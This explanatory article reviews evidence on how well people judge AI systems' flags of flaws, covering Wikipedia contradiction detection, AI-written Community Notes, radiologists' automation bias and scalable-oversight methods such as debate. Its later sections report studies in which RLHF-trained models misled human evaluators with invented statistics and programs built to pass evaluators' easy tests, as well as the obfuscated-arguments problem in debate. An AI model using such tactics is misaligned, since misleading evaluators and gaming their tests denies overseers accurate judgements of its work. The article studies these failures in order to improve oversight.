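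The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer, for example, stated that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's own article gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 33 or 34. The judge only has to subtract the dates and check that both articles are about the same man, which is possible because both mention his design for the same ministry building. Someone who read only the article on Niemeyer would have no reason to doubt Costa's age.

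Semnani and colleagues write that people are generally good at confirming such contradictions but struggle to find the relevant pages. This fits the expectation that judging is easier than finding, but they base the claim on preliminary studies for which they give no rates.

CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of the flags, or 52%. From this, the researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict something else in Wikipedia, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The true share is probably higher because CLAIRE misses an unknown number of contradictions. As in the audit of AI papers, the 52% is a confirmation rate and may differ from CLAIRE's precision.

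False flags can include genuine quotations. Wikipedia's article on the gun designer John Browning listed a half-brother, Jonathan Browning, born in 1859. Another article gave 1805 as the birth year of the gunmaker Jonathan Browning, but this Jonathan was John's father. Two other articles gave different formulas for the mineral chrysoberyl, Al₂BeO₄ and BeAl₂O₄, and a judge needs some chemistry to know that both are acceptable. CLAIRE also raised false flags about rounded numbers, translated names and statements about different periods.

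Quotations therefore work best when the judge can tell whether they refer to the same thing. Semnani and colleagues found that bare search results could confuse people who didn't know a subject, so CLAIRE also explains technical terms and distinguishes people with similar names. Jain and colleagues got their best results without any explanation from the AI. The results may differ because CLAIRE's additions help people understand the evidence, whereas the explanations in Jain and colleagues' experiment argued for a verdict. These experiments didn't compare the two directly.

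Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. They spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with the extension, and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. All the articles came from a pool that the researchers knew contained several contradictions, so the experiment can't show how editors would handle flags on a sound article. Some editors complained about false positives.

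A tool can also raise more flags than people have time to judge. One editor was impressed that the extension showed 126 inconsistencies within a few minutes. The people Semnani and colleagues hired to label facts for a dataset took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact. At that rate, judging 126 flags would take more than 13 hours.

A contradiction between two passages shows only that at least one of them is wrong or that they use different definitions. A flag that two articles disagree can therefore be correct even if the article under review is accurate. To correct the article, an editor has to find out which passage is right, usually by checking the original sources.

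For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025), an experienced editor, asked ChatGPT every day for a month to find an error of any kind in the article featured on Wikipedia's main page. Bayer judged that it found at least one valid error in 28 of the 31 articles. The 90% is the share of articles in which ChatGPT found a valid error, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's claims were correct. If ChatGPT had made one valid and four invalid claims about every article, the figure would have been 100% even though only 20% of its claims were valid.

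### AI-written notes on X

Far more people judge AI-written fact checks on the social network X. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025, but people still rate them.

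Two evaluations seem to give conflicting results on how well AI notes do. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by AI. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes that their own AI writer wrote over three months with human notes on the same posts. The last row of the table is calculated from their other results.

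| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute: rated helpful, out of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute: rated helpful, out of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker: rated helpful, out of all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: rated helpful, out of notes with a verdict | 92% | 81% |

The difference between the first and third rows probably comes from which posts people wrote about and when. AI systems could write notes only after enough users had flagged a post as possibly misleading, while people could write about any post at any time. In Li and Bakker's comparison, both kinds of note were about flagged posts, but the human notes usually came first and had a median of 51 ratings, versus 22 for the AI notes. Notes with few ratings are less likely to qualify.

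Li and Bakker also looked only at people who had rated every note on a post. On average, these people scored the AI notes slightly higher than the human notes. When they rated an AI note and a human note on the same post differently, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

These percentages don't measure how many notes are true. Most notes never get a verdict, often because too few people rate them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an earlier analysis which found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any. Other notes get plenty of ratings but stay hidden, even if they are true, because their support comes mainly from one political side. A false note can also be displayed if it convinces both sides.

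Notes with a verdict are also an unusual selection. They attracted enough ratings to reach a verdict, and they may be easier for raters to agree on than the rest. We therefore can't infer from the 88.8% how the undecided notes would have fared.

Raters can also reject an accurate note. In Li and Bakker's data, people who gave unfavourable or lukewarm ratings could select reasons. They marked AI notes as unnecessary in 37% of these ratings and human notes in 26%, but marked both kinds as incorrect about equally often, in 24% and 23%. The AI writer sometimes took jokes or opinions literally and corrected them, which can produce a factually accurate note on a post that was not misleading.

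AI writers are getting better at predicting what raters will approve. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest AI writer, which their own team at SpaceXAI built. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that people rated helpful. One of its models learned to write notes from data about what people had previously found helpful, and another discards drafts that seem unlikely to earn a helpful rating. The system also deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers' time, but it also removes notes before they can receive an unfavourable verdict, so a success rate based only on verdicts would be misleadingly high.

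Some of the filters encourage evidence that raters can check. For instance, if a note claims that a picture has been taken out of context, one filter requires a cited page to show the exact picture in its original context. A rater can then compare the two images instead of trusting the note. However, training a critic to win approval rewards whatever persuades raters, which can include a neutral tone and respectable sources even when the note is wrong.

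There is some independent evidence that Community Notes are accurate. *Needs More Ratings* also reports that medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The original study dates from 2024, before AI systems could write notes, and vaccines have unusually good published sources. To estimate H and F for AI notes, fact-checkers would have to assess a random sample of all the notes the AI writers proposed, including those that raters rejected or the writers deleted.

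## False and misleading claims of flaws

A judge can accept a false claim of a flaw without believing it. Suppose a critic warns that a program might mishandle an unusual input. If adding the suggested safeguard takes a minute and showing that it's unnecessary takes an hour, a busy developer will probably add it. Rejecting a machine's claim can also be risky. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists used an AI system that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels). Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

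Other judges lack the knowledge to reject a flag. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues on legal, surgical and translation questions, one participant couldn't follow a legal question and felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", since AI is usually right. The AI was wrong that time, but the reasoning was sensible. Suppose a judge's own check suggests that a flag is false. The odds that the flag is nevertheless true are

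(true flags / false flags) × (1 − H) / (1 − F)

The programmers who judged assertions had an H of 74% and an F of 51%. When a judge this weak thinks a flag is false, the odds that it is actually true depend on the critic's precision. If 95% of the critic's flags are true, the odds are 19 × 0.26 / 0.49, or about 10 to 1, and the judge should accept the flag anyway. If only half are true, the odds are about 1 to 2 and the judge should reject it. As a critic becomes more precise, a weak judge therefore has less reason to overrule it, but a judge who defers to the critic also accepts the few false flags that remain.

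Wording may also persuade people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent and confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no studies that tested this directly. The wrong explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues misled people, but each one also gave a verdict, and the verdict may have persuaded them rather than the wording.

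### How radiologists judge machine marks

Medical imaging provides the best measurements of how people respond to a machine's false flags. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up can show whether a patient had the disease, so researchers know which flags were true. The flag is usually a mark on the image, which gives a location but no explanation.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues came close to measuring H and F in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026). They used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A first reader, either an AI system or one of five radiologists, marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case and could keep the marks, dismiss them or add their own. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, which treat each breast separately and combine AI and human first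 readers.

| What the first reader did | Readings | Second reader judged the breast suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked a cancer | 316 | 303 (96%) |
| Marked a healthy breast | 394 | 201 (51%) |
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Left a healthy breast unmarked | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The first two rows are approximately H and F, and they give a d′ of about 1.7. Although the radiologists accepted half of the false marks, they therefore told true marks from false ones much better than the programmers judged assertions. The 38% resembles D, but it covers only cancers that the first reader had missed, which were probably harder than average. A second reader who replaced one false mark with another would also count as having accepted the first.

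Rejection rates depended on what the AI had marked. The second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large calcium deposits, 46% on small deposits and 21% on masses. A single F for a critic may therefore not show that judges usually accept one kind of false flag.

The second readers dismissed the AI's marks more readily than their colleagues' marks. After accounting for whether the first reader was right, their odds of reaching the correct verdict were about twice as high when that reader was the AI, mainly because they dismissed more of its false marks. But they also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks and none of the radiologists'. The AI was the first reader in about half of the cases and found cancers about as often as the radiologists did, so those 13 were roughly 8% of its correct marks. Telling second readers who had made the marks raised the share of cases in which they corrected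 an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

Radiologists were much less sceptical in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

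| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, the closest equivalent to a false flag. However, these figures cover errors in both directions, and choosing the exact category on a scale is harder than deciding whether a mark is real. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so these figures can't be compared with their unaided accuracy.

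Kim and colleagues had radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without the AI's marks, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had a false mark. In 30 readings of the falsely marked vessels, inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm 19 times without the marks but only 7 times with them. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the marks, compared with 9 times without. Moderately experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm 18 times without the marks and 14 times with them, while very experienced radiologists were certain 19 times either way.

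With the same marks, the inexperienced radiologists found all of the aneurysms, compared with 69% without help. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports an experiment in Singapore in which AI assistance raised the share of cancers that junior residents detected from 56.9% to 61.6%. The residents also cleared slightly more of the healthy cases. People can therefore be misled by false marks and still benefit from the system overall.

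### When most flags are false alarms

Diseases, like bugs in mature software, can be so rare that most flags are false. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If an AI system flagged 95% of them and 10% of everyone else, only 16% of the people it flagged would have an aneurysm. Judges who see this many false alarms may learn to discount the flags. They may also start to treat an unflagged image as safe.

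*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports evidence of the second reaction. The researchers gave 20 readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, with marks from a system the readers had used before. They deliberately chose many cancers the system had missed. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without marks.

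| Correct decisions | With the system | Without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, falsely marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The false marks on healthy cases did no apparent harm. The groups differed most on cancers with no marks, where readers with the system were right less than half as often as readers without it. Six of these cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but even with those excluded, readers were right 33% of the time with the system and 54% without it. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the readers themselves.

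Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully. They may also have noticed something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the system hadn't marked it. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this can be rational when a system marks nearly everything, since the absence of a mark may then be more informative than its presence.

These effects may not show up in overall accuracy. In an earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the same system, and it made no significant difference on average. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) examined the readers' notes from that trial on individual spots in the less obvious cancer cases. A correct mark made readers about 3 percentage points more likely to call a cancerous spot suspicious, while a false mark made them about 5 points more likely to call a harmless spot suspicious. When the system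 failed to mark a cancerous spot correctly, readers were about 4 points less likely to call it suspicious.

The notes also showed that 13.5% of the decisions to recall these patients for more tests were based on the wrong spot. These decisions were right, but the readers had not identified the cancer, so scoring only the decisions would count them as successes.

The most accurate readers, perhaps one or two in ten, seemed to react differently. The researchers' statistical model estimated that a correct mark made them more likely to dismiss a moderately difficult cancer. They may have learned that marks on slightly suspicious spots are usually false. This estimate is exploratory, but it suggests that false alarms can lead good judges to reject correct flags.

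A false mark can even reassure people. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a 2026 experiment in which ten readers judged 60 cases, first alone and then with AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the share that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. But when it falsely marked a healthy case, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100. On one healthy mammogram with scores between 10 and 35, the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. Readers may have taken the low scores to mean that the spots were probably harmless.

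Experiments like these contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and readers may adjust their thresholds in response. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes how this could happen without their noticing. H and F may therefore both be higher in an experiment than in a clinic. Even if they were the same, far more of the accepted flags would be false in a clinic. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that with 6 cancers per 1,000 screenings, starting with the AI would lead to 208 recalls per 1,000, of which fewer than 3% would be for cancer.

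### Critics that learn what convinces people

The AI system used by Sossavi and colleagues was trained to outline suspicious areas and wasn't rewarded for convincing radiologists that its false marks were right. Judges can learn to recognise the mistakes of such a system if they follow a pattern, such as the square roots that went missing when software converted the AI papers to text. Training a critic on human approval can remove the patterns that make its mistakes recognisable.

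McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT partly by applying RLHF to contractors' ratings of critiques. They told the contractors to favour accurate critiques, but a contractor who can't tell that a claimed flaw is false will rate it as if it were true. The critic then learns to produce more claims like it, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

Suppose half of a critic's false flags are clumsy, and judges accept 20% of them, while the other half are convincing, and judges accept 80%. F is then 50%. If training removes the clumsy flags, F rises to 80% even though the judges have not changed. An F measured before training may therefore greatly underestimate F afterwards. Training the critic on judges' approval can also discourage true flags about subtle flaws, because judges often reject those flags.

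Planted flaws can help people judge critiques. Contractors inserted bugs into most of the code used to train CriticGPT, so they knew of at least one flaw a good critique should mention. McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained on unmodified code performed worse. But knowing about one bug isn't enough to judge whether a critique's other claims are true.

Rewarding persuasion alone seems to encourage misleading tactics. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for how much their messages changed recipients' beliefs. In the main test, the models argued about historical criminal trials and could only select from the evidence provided. Several kinds of misleading persuasion became substantially more common across models and subjects.

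The best-known experiment on how such training affects human judges is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs tended to write simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

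| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after training | All judgements that were wrong, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more outputs from trained models than from untrained ones, though the trained models' outputs were hardly any more accurate. One model defended a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but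 often failed the evaluator's first one.

The people in this experiment judged work rather than claimed flaws, so it measures how often they missed flaws. But a critique can also contain a hidden error, and training a critic on approval could have the same effect.

A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. It found that the software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was.

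Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying about the same. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy barely improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the experiment with people, and they agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

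The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence of what can happen when whatever provides the reward has no access to the facts. A judge who lacks the knowledge to check a critic is in the same position.

### Giving the critic an opponent

One remedy is to have a second AI argue against the first. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for one answer. In most experiments, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

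In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read. The human debaters and consultants had the text and could quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. About half of the consultancy errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Nearly half of the debate errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid.

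Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters for similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested only AI judges, on a wider range of tasks, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Debate also clearly beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed otherwise.

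Consultancy of this kind is easy to beat, because judges who always agree with the consultant are right only half the time. Real AI systems are usually right more often than that. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so judges can reach high accuracy by copying a good consultant. Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

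Their own small test of debate, described earlier, didn't show such an advantage either. People who saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only talked to it and 75% for the model alone. But neither side could reply to the other, so this tested little of what a debate could offer. Human judges did improve in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, so debate can help in at least some settings.

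An opponent is most useful when a false claim of a flaw has a short rebuttal. If a critic says a contract never defines a term, the opponent can quote the definition from page 900, and the judge doesn't have to search the whole contract. But if the critic says a proof has a gap, the opponent may need several pages of mathematics to show that it doesn't, and a judge who couldn't assess the original step may not be able to assess those pages either.

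### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano describe a harder problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A debater can make a long argument that is wrong somewhere, although neither debater can say where. The opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge a false step.

Suppose a debater claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors, so the opponent may know that at least one of the ten claims is false without knowing which. If only one is false, a random challenge has a 1 in 10 chance of picking it. The debater can then divide the challenged range into ten smaller ones, and after three rounds the chance of having picked the false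 claim every time is 1 in 1,000.

The judge could settle this particular debate by running the quick test, but many arguments about science or policy have no such test. If the judge sided with the debater whenever the opponent failed to find the error, debaters could win by making obscure arguments, but if the judge sided with the opponent whenever they insisted that there was an error somewhere, debaters with long, correct arguments would lose. Flags could have the same problem, since a critic might build a long, faulty case against a sound proof, or correctly sense that a proof is wrong without being able to say where.

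Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a different kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

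The estimator no longer has to find the error. In the example, it could give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, which allows for one to be false. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong, and it can't do that without knowing more about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

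One assumption of the proof is that a true conclusion has an argument that doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If the prover divided the possible factors into a million ranges, the estimator could give each claim a 99.9999% chance of being true. Even if the number were prime, an honest prover would struggle to show that the chance should be 100%, yet the conclusion depends on the difference. The guarantee doesn't cover arguments like this. The proof also concerns idealised debaters and judges, so experiments would still have to show that people can judge the final, smallest claims accurately.

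### Cheaper precautions

Asking people to judge the work before they see any flags is much simpler than organising a debate. It lets them search for flaws on their own, which matters because code reviewers who started with an automatic review looked mostly at the places it flagged. But it doesn't necessarily stop the machine's output from misleading them afterwards. Alberdi and colleagues told readers to examine each mammogram before looking at the marks, and those readers still missed more cancers than the group without marks, though they may not always have followed the instruction. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants recorded an estimate in advance and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

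Recording a first verdict lets a supervisor measure how often flags change people's minds for better or worse. But people then have to do the whole search themselves, so the critic no longer saves them time.

Requiring a witness makes a false flag harder to defend and often easier to reject. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues supports this indirectly, since selected quotations helped people with the hardest sentences, while the AI's reasoning and verdict misled them when the AI was wrong. But the invented statistics in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also looked like evidence, so requiring witnesses works only if someone checks them. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in its source or that a program fails on a particular input, which leaves the judge to decide whether the quotation is misleading or the failure matters. For a mark on a mammogram, the decisive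 check may be a biopsy, and requiring one for every flag would defeat the purpose of having a judge.

A filter can discard doubtful flags before anyone sees them. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + weight × number of passages criticised

A larger weight favours critiques that raise more problems, and a smaller weight favours shorter ones with fewer invented bugs. This produced longer, more comprehensive critiques with a lower rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints. However, the filter uses predicted human ratings, so it is best at removing false flags that people would have rejected anyway. In the earlier example, suppose the critic raises 100 false flags, half clumsy and half convincing, and judges accept 50. If a filter removes all the clumsy ones, judges see half as many false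 flags but still accept 40.

A filter that runs the code, like the one Farrag tested on bug reports, doesn't depend on how convincing a flag is, so it can remove false flags that would have fooled the judge. But Farrag's filter also dismissed some correct rejections of buggy programs.

Filtering also saves time. In the experiment that AuntMinnie describes, readers took 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. But a stricter filter leaves more real flaws unflagged, and readers in that experiment did much worse on the cancers that the AI missed. The researchers recommend that developers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. The inexperienced radiologists in the aneurysm experiment often couldn't dismiss them, however, so a system set up for specialists might lead to many unnecessary scans when trainees use it.
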